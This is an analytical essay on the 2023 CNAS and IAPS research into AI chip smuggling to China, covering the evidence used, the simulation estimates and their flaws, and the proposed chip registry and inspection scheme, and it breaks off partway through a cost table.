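# "Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China": the 2023 CNAS Paper as an Example of Open-Source Policy Research

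## What the paper asked and what public evidence it had

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) is a working paper about the illegal trade in advanced AI chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it on 24 October 2023 with funding from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation. Tim Fist, then a fellow at CNAS, was the lead author, and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, was his co-author. IAPS had published a much longer study, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), twenty days earlier.

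The CNAS paper summarizes and extends that longer IAPS report, which contains most of the evidence. The IAPS report's recommendations, in turn, come from a memo that Fist and Grunewald had circulated privately among US policymakers. Agreement between the two publications therefore doesn't independently confirm either one.

Fist and Grunewald asked how much AI chip smuggling to China was already happening, what would push people linked to the Chinese state to do it on a large scale, how many smuggled chips would be too many, how many Washington should expect in the coming years, and which countermeasures were worth their cost. Their main estimate addresses the fourth question: thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if China-linked actors try in earnest. It is a forecast rather than a count of chips already smuggled, about which they had very little evidence.

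### The chips and the rules

Developers train a large AI model by splitting the calculation across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. In 2023 the leading chips for this were Nvidia's A100 (2020) and H100 (2022). Grunewald and Aird collected what was known about the clusters that AI companies were building. Meta had begun building one with 16,000 A100s, the start-up Inflection planned one with 22,000 H100s, and OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100s to train GPT-4, by one outside estimate. Grunewald and Aird used 25,000 chips a year as their benchmark for large-scale smuggling. They call the figure somewhat arbitrary, but argue that that many chips a year could sustain at least one Chinese AI lab.

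On 7 October 2022 the United States barred exports of advanced AI chips to China without a licence. The rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its interconnect, the link over which it exchanges data with other chips, had to reach 600 gigabytes per second, and its peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations had to reach 4.8 × 10¹⁵. Nvidia could therefore sell chips to China legally by slowing the interconnect and leaving the rest of the chip much as it was, and it made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market this way. Chinese technology companies ordered about $5 billion worth of these chips in 2023.

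On 17 October 2023, a week before the CNAS paper came out, the US government announced that it would drop the interconnect test and judge chips by their processing power and their processing power per unit of chip area. Under the new rules, the A800 and H800 needed licences too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is in charge of US export controls. It handles licence applications, checks foreign buyers, investigates violations and can put companies on lists that cut them off from US goods. In 2023 it had about 550 full-time staff for everything it controls, from sensors to advanced materials, and about 240 of them worked on enforcement.

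As of early December 2026, Washington allows the H200, a successor to the H100, into China case by case (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), while Congress is close to barring the newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Nvidia's acting chief executive said on 17 November that the company would stop selling the H200 there (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). A BIS rule in force since 19 November also requires licences for advanced chips bound for five more countries or for data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

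### Chips on sale

The most direct evidence in 2023 came from journalists. In June, Reuters reporters spoke with sellers in Hong Kong and mainland China, including Shenzhen, and found that small numbers of A100s were easy to buy. They cost $19,150 apiece, compared with a normal retail price of about $10,000. The sellers said the chips came from stock left over after Nvidia's large deliveries to US firms and from imports through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore.

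This evidence showed that a market existed and gave a first hint of the routes, but it did not show how many of the chips had entered China illegally. A100s could be legally exported to China until October 2022. Grunewald and Aird cite two estimates of how many were in the country in May 2023, one of 40,000 to 50,000 and the other of 200,000. Most of those were imported lawfully before the controls. An A100 on sale in Shenzhen might have been smuggled in recently or might have come from a company's old stock, as the authors acknowledge in a footnote.

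A video on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, was clearer evidence of smuggling, but on a smaller scale. It showed someone who seemed to have four H100s, half the number in a standard Nvidia server. Nvidia began shipping the H100 around the time the controls took effect, so nobody could ever legally import one into China. If the chips in the video were genuine, they had entered China in violation of the controls.

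The prices that Grunewald and Aird gathered suggest that mark-ups are a poor measure of the smuggling trade, since they can reflect a shortage as well as the difficulty of getting chips past a border. The H100s in the video cost about $42,000 each, 25% above retail, and the A100s in the Reuters report were priced 91% above retail. The largest mark-up was on the A800, which was still legal to import. The technology site Wccftech reported a price of $36,500 for it, which Grunewald and Aird put at 140% above retail. They attributed that mark-up to the severe shortage in China in 2023, which would also have raised the price of smuggled chips, whatever it cost to smuggle them.

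### Filings, statistics and unnamed experts

"Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" uses Nvidia's filings with US regulators to work out where chips could leave the lawful trade. It reconstructs a likely path for each chip: TSMC makes it in Taiwan, other firms test and package it, Nvidia checks its quality, an electronics manufacturer builds it into a product, and the product goes to customers, distributors and server makers. The countries in which several of these steps take place remained uncertain.

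The filings showed the order of the steps. From this, "Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" concludes that large-scale diversion would have to start with a purchase, on the assumption that Nvidia, which has to deliver on time, follows its goods closely and would soon notice if a large share went missing. The paper puts the chance at about 80% that smugglers seeking more than 25,000 Nvidia chips a year could get them only by buying modest amounts from many distributors, or in bulk from Nvidia or the server makers. That judgment shaped the scenarios it simulates. The filings did not show who bought from the distributors or how thoroughly anyone screened the buyers, and the paper lists procurement and compliance among the subjects on which public information is scarce.

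BIS publishes figures on its own work, which are better evidence of how closely the US government was watching than of how much smuggling there was. In 2021 its officers abroad carried out about 1,000 checks in 49 countries, or roughly 20 per country across all controlled goods. Nine in ten took place after shipment, to verify that the goods had arrived and that the buyer was using them as promised. BIS had nine export control officers overseas, and the one in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. In the same year, BIS cases led to the conviction of 50 people and companies, compared with 30 to 40 in most of the preceding years, and to $2.8 million in fines.

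None of this was specific to AI chips, and Grunewald and Aird knew of no US enforcement effort against AI chip smuggling. The closest was the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which BIS and the Justice Department had set up in February 2023 to pursue illegal exports of sensitive technology. By August it had brought charges against at least four people, but as far as Grunewald and Aird could tell, none of the charges concerned AI chips or advanced chipmaking equipment.

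"Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" suggests that no one had been charged with smuggling AI chips by August 2023 because there may have been little such smuggling. That is possible, but the controls were then only ten months old, and the paper also notes that criminal export cases take years, so a lack of charges is about what one would expect either way. Court cases could therefore serve only as background for the 2023 estimates, because they concerned other goods. Indictments over AI chips came later.

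"Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" relies on unnamed sources where documents were lacking. Its footnotes refer to export enforcement experts, a former employee of an AI chip company and someone who had helped to place a large order for Nvidia chips. These sources provided several facts that matter to the estimates. Distributors seldom keep large stocks, and Nvidia decides which customers get chips even when the order goes through a server maker. One buyer had heard from Nvidia after the purchase only when broken chips needed replacing, which bears on whether a seller would notice that its chips had moved. An enforcement expert who heard one of the paper's scenarios thought it was feasible and could run for years unnoticed.

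Accounts from anonymous sources are not strictly open-source evidence, if that means information anyone can lawfully obtain. A reader can look up the Reuters article or the BIS annual report, but cannot question an anonymous buyer or find out whether that buyer's experience was typical. Several claims rely on a single anonymous source, but the paper marks these claims, so a reader can see which parts of the argument to discount.

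### Precedents and what customs data can reveal

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* also looked at smuggling of other goods. Iran and North Korea built their nuclear programmes partly on equipment bought abroad in breach of export controls. Between 2008 and 2014, one smuggling network supplied firms tied to Russia's military with more than $65 million worth of sensitive US chips. The closest example to AI chip smuggling is from 2022, when about $570 million worth of US chips reached Russia from mainland China and Hong Kong despite sanctions. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, trace this figure to customs data analysed by the newspaper Nikkei Asia, and give $51 million for the year before.

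An elevenfold rise in one year is strong evidence that traders in China and Hong Kong could reroute US chips to Russia in bulk. But those chips were leaving China, and most were a different kind of product from cutting-edge AI chips. Grunewald and Aird point out that the chips Russia wanted had many suppliers, whereas cutting-edge AI chips came from essentially one, which should make them easier to track. They also note the limits of a 2022 Georgetown University study, which found that Chinese military units had obtained US-designed AI chips despite rules against it. Other Chinese buyers could legally import the same chips at that time, so the military's chips had changed hands inside China rather than being smuggled across its border.

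The Russian figure came from trade records. "Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" could not use the same method for AI chips entering China because it had no data on AI chip imports for any country. Even general chip statistics would have been hard to interpret, because China was legally buying billions of dollars' worth of AI chips at the time, and a few thousand controlled ones would not have been noticeable among them.

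### Ranking countries by proxy

So Grunewald and Aird used trade data only to judge which reexport countries smugglers would be likely to use. A reexport country is a third country where someone buys the chips before they are sent on to China. Grunewald and Aird set Western countries aside from the start as unlikely. For the rest, they asked how easily a smuggler could buy AI chips there without attracting notice, and how easily the chips could then reach China.

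For buying, the factor to which they gave most weight was local demand, because a large order from a country with little use for AI chips would look odd to the seller. They estimated demand from four stand-ins:

- the value of a country's imports of office and telecommunications equipment
- private investment in AI, for which they had figures on only 15 countries
- the number of Google and Amazon data centre sites
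- the number of distributors listed by Nvidia and its competitor AMD

After demand, the next factor was the rule of law, measured by the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks 180 countries by perceived corruption. Political closeness to China came next, and whether many people speak a Chinese language came last. For shipping, the paper gave the most weight to busy container ports and cargo airports, where inspectors are less likely to open any one consignment, and the next most to electronics exports to China. Those exports were already a proxy, and because the paper lacked figures for exports to the mainland, it used exports to Hong Kong instead.

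No formula combined these numbers. The authors looked at them and gave each country a verdict on each step, which they label "roughly guessed". A country made the list if one step looked clearly feasible and the other at least possibly so. Three cases from Grunewald and Aird illustrate how this worked:

| Country | Nvidia and AMD distributors | World rank of busiest container port | Corruption index (1 = cleanest) | Buying chips | Shipping to China |
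|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 2 | 5 | Feasible | Feasible |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 39 | 54 | Feasible | Maybe |
| Pakistan | 0 | Not in top 50 | 140 | Not feasible | Feasible |

"Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" lists Singapore as a possible smuggling route because of its trade volume and because enforcement experts said many smuggled goods pass through it, although its very low corruption counts against it. Neither Saudi Arabia nor Pakistan had a listed distributor, but the paper treats buying chips as feasible in Saudi Arabia and not in Pakistan. According to press reports, Saudi Arabia had ordered at least 3,000 H100s and planned to develop its own language models, so another order from there would not seem unusual. The paper excludes Pakistan despite its border with China and its close ties to Beijing.

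Six of the ten members on the full list are in Southeast Asia: Vietnam, Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines. The other four are Taiwan, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In the CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald name all of these except Saudi Arabia when they discuss where the United States should encourage checks on buyers.

The proxies measure where an order for AI chips would look normal, which is a reasonable guide to where a careful smuggler would go but not a record of where any smuggler went. The only direct evidence on routes, the Reuters sellers' mention of India, Taiwan and Singapore, fits the list, but it was already known when the list was drawn up. A later comparison is a little more independent. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS extended its licence requirement in November 2026 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing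 the risk of diversion. All of these except Brazil were on the 2023 list. "Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" had considered Brazil and marked it "maybe" on both steps.

### The guess for 2023

Using this material, Grunewald and Aird guessed that the number of controlled AI chips smuggled into China in 2023 would be in the hundreds. Their 95% confidence interval was 25 to 5,000, a 200-fold range. This means they were 95% confident that the true number lay in that range, based on their own judgment rather than a statistical sample.

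The authors show no calculation for their guess. They base it on the Reuters report, the four H100s and an argument about motive. Chinese buyers could still get the A800 and H800 legally, and those chips performed nearly as well as the originals, so few people had reason to pay a smuggler. The authors also guessed that with enough A800s and H800s on the market, smuggling of the better chips would almost stop. The argument is sensible for most of 2023, but the tightening of export controls on 17 October removed the legal substitutes it depended on.

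A week after that announcement, Fist and Grunewald repeated the guess slightly more loosely, as "likely in the hundreds, but plausibly in the low thousands". They added that independent entrepreneurs, more than state-backed networks, seemed to be running the trade.

Even 5,000 chips would be only a fifth of the paper's 25,000-chip threshold for large-scale smuggling. It is doubtful that the evidence could rule out a larger number. Reporters who visit small dealers find small quantities, and a company that imported whole servers for a single customer would have had no reason to display them in a shop. Journalists investigated larger deals only later.

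In their 2025 update, Grunewald and Fist explain that outsiders struggle to document chip smuggling because the details they need would lead straight to enforcement: which company exported the chips, who took part in the deal and what the serial numbers were. The US government often lacks these facts too. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia and, as of May 2024, reportedly two in-house Mandarin speakers. Grunewald and Fist therefore argue that a lack of detailed data on large-scale smuggling does not prove that none occurs.

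Independent researchers uncovered large-scale chip smuggling to Russia partly by studying Russian military hardware that Ukrainian soldiers had collected on the battlefield. They have no similar source of evidence for China, because smuggled AI chips end up in data centres, where outsiders cannot examine them. Researchers also lack access to private business data, such as distributors' sales records. Anyone who tries to gather evidence inside China, especially with Chinese citizens, risks retribution from the Communist Party's security apparatus.

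## How the authors turned thin evidence into an estimate

The evidence on actual smuggling was too thin to extrapolate from, so Grunewald and Aird asked how many chips would reach China if people tied to the Chinese state set out to smuggle them in bulk. They described two ways of doing it, gave each quantity a range, ran a simulation, and then used their judgment to adjust the result.

### The conditions attached to the estimate

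In their estimate, Grunewald and Aird assume that "China-linked actors" are trying to smuggle chips. They use the term for people or groups connected to the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, including those with only the state's tacit approval. If the Chinese state backs the effort, Chinese customs will not stand in the way, and smugglers only have to get past sellers and officials in the reexport country.

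Grunewald and Aird set the scenario in 2025, with the operation running from 1 January, because such an operation would take time to build. They also expected no large effort before Nvidia's next generation came out, since the chips that China could still buy legally in 2023 were close to the controlled ones. Chips were also so scarce in 2023 that even a well-run smuggling network might have struggled to buy many, but the authors expected the shortage to ease within two years.

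They also assumed that BIS could move existing staff onto AI chips but would get no more money and no new measures against chip smuggling. Under those conditions, they estimated about a 70% chance that BIS would suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of the flow first passing 25,000 chips a year.

Grunewald and Aird acknowledge that all three choices push the figure above their best guess of what would really happen. They justify assuming no new countermeasures by saying that the estimate should help people decide whether to adopt some. If Congress were almost certain to fund a programme that would stop most smuggling, an ordinary forecast would show little smuggling, and a reader might conclude that the programme was unnecessary.

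The estimate is therefore conditional on China-linked actors trying to smuggle chips, and it does not predict how many chips smugglers would actually move in 2025. A prediction would also need the probability of an attempt, which Grunewald and Aird do not give. They list seven factors that affect it, including the quality gap between legal and controlled chips and the price Chinese buyers would pay, and conclude that smuggling would probably grow. If the chance of a serious attempt were 50%, a 20% chance of large-scale smuggling given an attempt would mean a chance of roughly 10% overall.

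### Two routes and their inputs

In one route, smugglers set up cloud companies in third countries as fronts. These companies rent out some computing power to real customers, but they exist mainly to buy chips in bulk from Nvidia or server makers and send most of them on to China. In the other route, many shell companies in several countries each buy a small number of chips from Nvidia's distributors. Grunewald and Aird chose these two because they could think of no others that would move as many chips, and because they thought each was more likely than not to work if someone tried it.

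| Route | Input | Central value | 95% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud fronts | Fronts operating at any time | 2 | 0.4 to 14 | Guess |
| Cloud fronts | Chips each front buys per year | 8,000 | 1,000 to 60,000 | Guess, compared with known orders |
| Cloud fronts | Share of chips sent to China | 80% | 40% to 99% | Guess |
| Shell companies | Nvidia distributors in ten countries | 21 | None given | Count from Nvidia's website |
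| Shell companies | Chance that a distributor sells to a shell company | 60% | None given | Guess |
| Shell companies | Growth in distributors by 2025 | 1.7 times | 1 to 3 times | Guess, prompted by Nvidia's rising sales |
| Shell companies | Shell companies per distributor | 3 | 0.3 to 35 | Guess |
| Shell companies | Chips each shell company buys per year | 100 | 10 to 1,000 | Guess, informed by interviews about distributors' stocks |
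| Both | Share of chips lost on the way | 2% | 0.1% to 12% | Guess, starting from a rule of thumb on container inspections |

The simulation draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the range containing the middle 95% of results is the confidence interval. Grunewald and Fist, who reused the two routes in 2025, call the method by its usual name, Monte Carlo simulation.

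### Checking the cloud fronts

A reader can check most of this with a calculator. For the cloud fronts, the central values give:

2 × 8,000 × 0.80 × 0.98 ≈ 12,500 chips

If the number of fronts and the size of their orders each follow a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of each quantity follows a bell curve. This distribution is a common choice for a quantity that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Its middle value is the square root of the low end times the high end, or √(0.4 × 14) ≈ 2.37 fronts and √(1,000 × 60,000) ≈ 7,750 chips. With those values the product is about 14,400. Grunewald and Aird report 14,000, with a 95% interval of 900 to 210,000, and the small difference seems to come from rounding.

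The interval is also consistent with the inputs. On the logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is about 0.91 for the number of fronts and 1.04 for the order size. If the two are independent, their variances add, so their product has a standard deviation of about 1.38 on the same scale. Ninety-five per cent of results then lie within a factor of about 15 of the median, or between roughly 950 and 216,000 chips. The other two inputs barely affect the width.

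The close match suggests that the simulation drew its inputs independently. In practice, the inputs would probably be correlated, since a seller who became suspicious of one front company would also scrutinize the others and large orders more closely. This would make very good and very bad years for the smugglers more likely than they are in the model.

Grunewald and Aird give reasons for the two inputs that matter, the number of fronts and the size of each order. They thought more than about ten fronts would attract too much scrutiny. They also thought no front would place an order big enough to make the news, so they kept the top of the order range below 100,000 chips. For comparison, they note that Amazon offered any customer clusters of up to about 4,000 A100s with minimal vetting, and that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had ordered about 100,000 Nvidia chips. These comparisons show that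 an order for 8,000 chips was not unusual in itself, but they are weaker evidence that Nvidia would accept one from a small, unknown cloud company.

### A gap in the shell-company figures

The same check fails for the shell companies. Of the 21 distributors, 60% sell to the smugglers, which makes 12.6. Growth of 1.7 times raises that to about 21, three shell companies each makes 64, and 100 chips each makes 6,400. After losses:

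21 × 0.60 × 1.7 × 3 × 100 × 0.98 ≈ 6,300 chips

Grunewald and Aird report 1,500, about a quarter as many. Their interval is 10 to 190,000, but combining the listed ranges in the same way as for the cloud fronts gives about 220 to 180,000. The upper ends are close, but the lower ends differ by a factor of more than 20.

The reported figures are consistent with one another, so a misprint is unlikely to explain the gap. A lognormal distribution with an interval of 10 to 190,000 has a median of about 1,400 and puts a little over 12% of its probability above 25,000 chips, close to the 13% that Grunewald and Aird give. The simulation may have included another source of variation, but nothing in the written assumptions accounts for the gap. Grunewald and Aird list programming and calculation errors among the reasons to be less certain than their intervals suggest.

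The gap affects how the routes compare. Shell companies would supply about a tenth as many chips as cloud fronts under the reported figures, but nearly half as many under the listed inputs. The listed inputs also raise shell companies' chance of supplying more than 25,000 chips from 13% to about 21%.

Grunewald and Aird also estimated that smuggling would add 3.2% to the price of a chip for cloud fronts and 25% for shell companies, if smugglers charged only enough to cover their costs. They were surprised that the first figure was so low, since each front would cost about $2.4 million a year to run, but that cost is spread over thousands of chips. They concluded that cost would probably not deter a state-backed effort. That seems reasonable for cloud fronts, but the interval for shell companies runs from 0.4% to 2,400%, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

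### Which guesses matter

Only one input in the model, the number of distributors (21), is a plain count, and it has no range. Nearly all the uncertainty in the cloud-front result comes from the number of fronts and the size of their orders. In the shell-company calculation, about 97% of the variance on the logarithmic scale comes from the number of shell companies per distributor and the number of chips each shell company buys. Interviews with industry insiders helped estimate the size of those purchases, but nobody had data on how many shell companies a distributor might serve without noticing.

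Grunewald and Fist say that the inputs to the later version of the model are based on real-world data "whenever possible". In 2023, such data was seldom available for the inputs that most affected the estimate. Counting distributors more carefully would have made the method look better documented but barely narrowed the interval.

### From two routes to 5,500 chips

Grunewald and Aird then formed what they call an all-things-considered view that 5,500 chips would be smuggled in 2025, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000, rising gradually in later years. They did not use a formula to get from the simulations to this estimate. They allowed for things the model left out, including chips from Nvidia's competitors, routes through several countries, and the possibility that smugglers would use both routes at once or neither. They also allowed for a general sense that smuggling on this scale is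 harder in practice than it looks.

The view in "Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" implies a chance of about 20% that more than 25,000 chips would be smuggled into China, the paper's benchmark for large-scale smuggling and enough for one Chinese AI lab. The authors expected this to hold for about the next five years, because smuggling would grow along with chip production even as training came to need more computing power.

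The 20% follows from the interval once one assumes a lognormal distribution:

- The natural logarithms of 150 and 200,000 are 5.01 and 12.21. The midpoint is 8.61, the logarithm of about 5,500.
- In a bell curve, 95% of the probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation is (12.21 − 5.01) ÷ (2 × 1.96) ≈ 1.84.
- The logarithm of 25,000 is 10.13, which is (10.13 − 8.61) ÷ 1.84 ≈ 0.83 standard deviations above the middle. About 20% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

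The same distribution has an average of about 30,000 chips, more than five times the median of 5,500, because it includes a small chance of a very large number. The median therefore understates the problem for a policymaker who cares about the expected number of chips. But the average depends heavily on the upper tail, where there was the least evidence.

The conclusion also depends on the threshold. In the CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald argue that the flow should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what a single lab needs. The distribution behind the 20% puts the chance of exceeding 1,000 chips at about 82%. So if China-linked actors try to smuggle chips, the same estimate makes large-scale smuggling look fairly unlikely but failure to keep the flow within that ideal range very likely.

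### Pollack's top-down estimate

Grunewald and Aird knew of only one earlier estimate, by Pollack in 2023. Pollack worked from the top down, estimating how many A100s Nvidia made each year and then what percentage might be diverted to China. Pollack's middle estimate was about 50 chips a year, with an interval of 0 to 40,000. It was that low because Pollack thought it quite possible that there was no smuggling at all. Grunewald and Aird reconstructed the distribution by placing 20% of the probability on zero and the rest on a lognormal curve, and found about a 3% chance of more than 25,000 chips.

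Since Reuters had by then found smuggled chips on sale, the authors ruled out zero and changed the interval to 10–40,000. They say this gives a middle value of 2,000 and a 4% chance of exceeding 25,000. The 4% is right for a lognormal distribution with that interval, but the middle value should be about 630.

| Estimate | Middle value | 95% interval | Chance of more than 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
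| Cloud fronts, 2025 | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 | 33% |
| Shell companies, 2025 | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 | 13% |
| Overall view, 2025 | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 | About 20% |
| Pollack, A100s per year | 50 | 0 to 40,000 | 3% |
| Pollack as revised by Grunewald and Aird | 2,000 (as reported) | 10 to 40,000 | 4% |

The two estimates differ partly because Pollack covered only the A100. Pollack also did not assume a concerted state-backed effort, so the estimates measure somewhat different things.

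A top-down calculation still helps in assessing the disagreement. Grunewald and Aird guessed that Nvidia would make about five million chips of its two latest generations in 2025. Smugglers would need only 0.5% of those to reach 25,000, and 4% to reach 200,000, the top of the overall interval. It is easier to debate whether 0.5% could be smuggled unnoticed than how many shell companies there are in Malaysia, although neither question had a documented answer in 2023.

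### "Thousands to tens of thousands"

In the CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald summarized the estimate as "thousands to tens of thousands" of chips a year, leaving out both the 5,500 and the 20%. If that phrase means 1,000 to 100,000 chips, about three quarters of the probability in the IAPS distribution falls within that range. Most of the rest is below 1,000, so the phrase excludes more probability at the low end than at the high end.

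Under various plausible assumptions, their simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips. That roughly matches the IAPS report's overall interval, but the shell-company simulation on its own went as low as ten. As a check, they note that the upper bound would be about 4% of all AI chips produced worldwide. This shows that the top of the range does not exceed the supply, but it is little help in judging how likely that outcome is, since nobody knew what share smugglers could obtain.

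Less than two years later, Grunewald and Fist recalled the October 2023 paper as estimating a 50% chance of more than 12,500 smuggled chips in 2024. That figure is more than double the IAPS report's middle value and applies to an earlier year. It equals the product of the central values for cloud fronts, but Grunewald and Fist do not explain where it comes from. Anyone testing the 2023 estimate against later evidence has to decide which of the two figures to use.

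### Guesses and false precision

A fair objection is that a simulation cannot turn guesses into evidence. Drawing the number of fronts thousands of times from a made-up range reveals nothing about how many fronts there could be. A reader may also mistake "95% CI" for the margin of error of a measurement.

Fist and Grunewald concede much of this in the CNAS paper. They write that the analysis involves "many subjective assessments" and that readers should take the figures mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling is "at least plausible".

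Even that more modest claim needs support from outside the simulation, because the simulation cannot show that the two routes would work. Grunewald and Aird chose them because they already thought each would probably work, and they built that belief into the inputs, for instance by assuming that 60% of distributors would sell to a shell company.

The estimate can show what large-scale smuggling would require. With the other inputs at their central values, smugglers would bring in about 25,000 chips a year if they used four cloud fronts instead of two, or if each shell company bought about 400 chips instead of 100. Either seems achievable for a determined, state-backed effort, and this is a better argument for plausibility than any of the percentages. A critic could respond that Nvidia or a server maker would turn such buyers away. Grunewald and Aird had little evidence to counter that objection,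 because so little was public about how sellers checked their buyers.

The objection is stronger against the exact figures, because nothing in the evidence clearly favours two fronts over one or four. Halving the overall median, with the same spread, would lower the chance of passing 25,000 chips from 20% to about 11%, and doubling it would raise the chance to about 33%. The 20% is best read as meaning that passing 25,000 chips is unlikely, but far from negligible.

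It is also unclear whether the guesses are too high or too low. Grunewald and Fist say their 2025 version of the model probably underestimates the difficulties of smuggling, because they looked more for ways it could succeed than for ways it could fail. Yet their middle estimate for 2024, which drew on new press reports, was around 140,000 chips, about 25 times the IAPS report's estimate of 5,500 for 2025.

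## From the estimate to proposals, and what became of them

Fist and Grunewald thought the U.S. government should act before there was proof of large-scale smuggling. Grunewald and Aird's reasons for this were that smuggling would probably grow, countermeasures take time to set up, and China could stockpile controlled chips in the meantime. They expected the six measures in their report, if all were adopted, to cut the chance of more than 25,000 chips being smuggled into China in 2025 from one in five to one in twenty or less. They show no calculation for this estimate, so it is also a judgment.

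### How they chose

Fist and Grunewald started with a "blue sky" list of about ten ideas. They explain in the CNAS paper that they looked for measures that would need no new money from Congress and would scale without using much government capacity, because the number of controlled chips abroad was growing fast. The measures should also act at the point of sale, where a few companies dominate the market, and work in any country, since Russia or a criminal group might also want the chips. Export control experts in government and industry then helped them filter and improve the list.

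The private memo to policymakers contained six recommendations, and the CNAS paper has four:

- BIS should pilot a registry of exported chips, with random inspections.
- The Commerce Department should consider a licence or reporting requirement for large exports, so that sellers screen their buyers properly.
- The US government should encourage countries in Southeast Asia and elsewhere to check end users themselves.
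- Congress should give BIS about $57 million more a year, starting in fiscal year 2025.

The request for $57 million breaks the rule against new appropriations. Fist and Grunewald concede that the money may be hard to get, but think BIS will need it as the stock of chips grows. About $45 million of the request comes from an earlier proposal by another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, to modernize BIS's enforcement. The rest would pay for the registry and inspections. Checks by foreign governments also fit the criteria poorly, since they would mostly happen after the sale and only in countries that agreed to them. Fist and Grunewald publish no scores, so it is hard to tell how strictly they applied their criteria.

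Grunewald and Aird were confident only about the registry and the budget, and wanted more research on the rest. They also named two ideas they had rejected: preparing penalties for countries where a lot of diversion happens, and writing a policy on the AI supply chain into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill where Congress was putting its chip controls three years later.

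### The registry and the sampling formula

BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. Under the proposal, anyone who exported a controlled chip, or passed it on abroad, would report its serial number and model, the end user, and the building meant to house it. The proposal was based on a 1996 reporting rule for high-performance computers. The CNAS paper calls that rule "existing", while Grunewald and Aird describe it as old and no longer in use.

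Every two weeks, BIS would select chips from the registry at random and require their owners to mail them, at short notice, to one of 30 US Commercial Service offices around the world. Staff would compare each chip's ID with the registry, look for tampering, check where the package came from and return the chip within a day or two. If an owner failed to produce a chip, BIS could investigate, visit the premises or temporarily bar the owner from buying more.

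Suppose that S controlled chips have been exported, that smugglers have taken N of them, and that BIS wants to discover this with probability p. A chip drawn at random is not one of the smuggled ones with probability 1 − N/S, so n draws all miss with probability (1 − N/S)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 1 − p and taking logarithms gives the number of inspections:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

Fist and Grunewald put S at 1 million, N at 10,000 and p at 90%:

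ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.99) = −2.3026 ÷ −0.01005 ≈ 229 inspections

To reach that level in every six-month period, BIS would need about 460 inspections a year, which the authors round up to 500. When N is small compared with S, the formula is approximately 2.3 × S/N, so the number of inspections grows in proportion to the stock. As the stock grows, BIS would still have to inspect roughly one chip in 2,200 each year, or one in 2,000 using the authors' rounded figure.

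| Exported chips | Smuggled chips to detect | Inspections per half-year | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 229 | About 460 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 2,301 | About 4,600 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 2,301 | About 4,600 |
| 1 million | 100 | 23,025 | About 46,000 |

Only the rows for 10,000 smuggled chips match cases in the paper. The other rows matter because Fist and Grunewald wanted to limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, and their programme would seldom detect so few. With a stock of 1 million chips, 229 inspections have a 20% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 smuggled chips. The chance is 72% for 5,500 smuggled chips, the IAPS report's middle estimate for 2025.

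The 90% is the chance of finding at least one smuggled chip if 10,000 have been smuggled. This differs from the chance that no smuggling on that scale occurred given a clean result, which also depends on how likely such smuggling seemed beforehand. Someone who put its probability at 20% should lower that to about 2.4% after 229 clean inspections.

### Where the calculation could fail

The formula works only if every smuggled chip is in the registry. If half were missing, the chance of detection would fall from 90% to 68%. Grunewald and Aird admit that chips bought inside the United States and smuggled straight out would never enter the registry, because nobody would have officially exported them. A duty to report all sales would close that gap, but they are unsure whether BIS has the authority to impose one. They consider buying chips domestically unpromising for smugglers, since US customs,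 chip makers and BIS can all watch domestic buyers more easily than foreign ones. The CNAS paper suggests that BIS could exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer, which would leave another, smaller gap.

BIS also has to choose the chips at random. Fist and Grunewald suggest inspecting risky buyers more often and trusted firms less often, which would help if BIS could tell them apart. But a front company that BIS trusted would then be inspected less often, and the 90% figure would no longer hold.

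The formula also treats all 10,000 chips as gone from the first day of the six months. If they leave at a steady rate, only about half are missing on average, and the chance of catching at least one by the end of the period is around 70%. Later rounds could still catch the same chips, so a gradual loss delays detection more than it prevents it.

Finally, the detection estimate assumes that a smuggled chip always fails inspection. The mail-in plan relies on a deadline too short for an owner to get a chip back from China without attracting notice. Fist and Grunewald state this premise but do not test it. If half of the smuggled chips passed, detection would again drop to 68%. They call on-site inspection the "gold standard", but dummy equipment was allegedly used to pass audits in the later Supermicro case, which suggests that visits can fail too.

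### What it would cost

The technical annex of the CNAS paper gives enough detail to rebuild the budget for 500 inspections a year:

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 33 people × $300,000 | $9.9 million |
| Replacement chips to lend to owners | 100 × $40,000 ÷ 5 years | $0.8 million |
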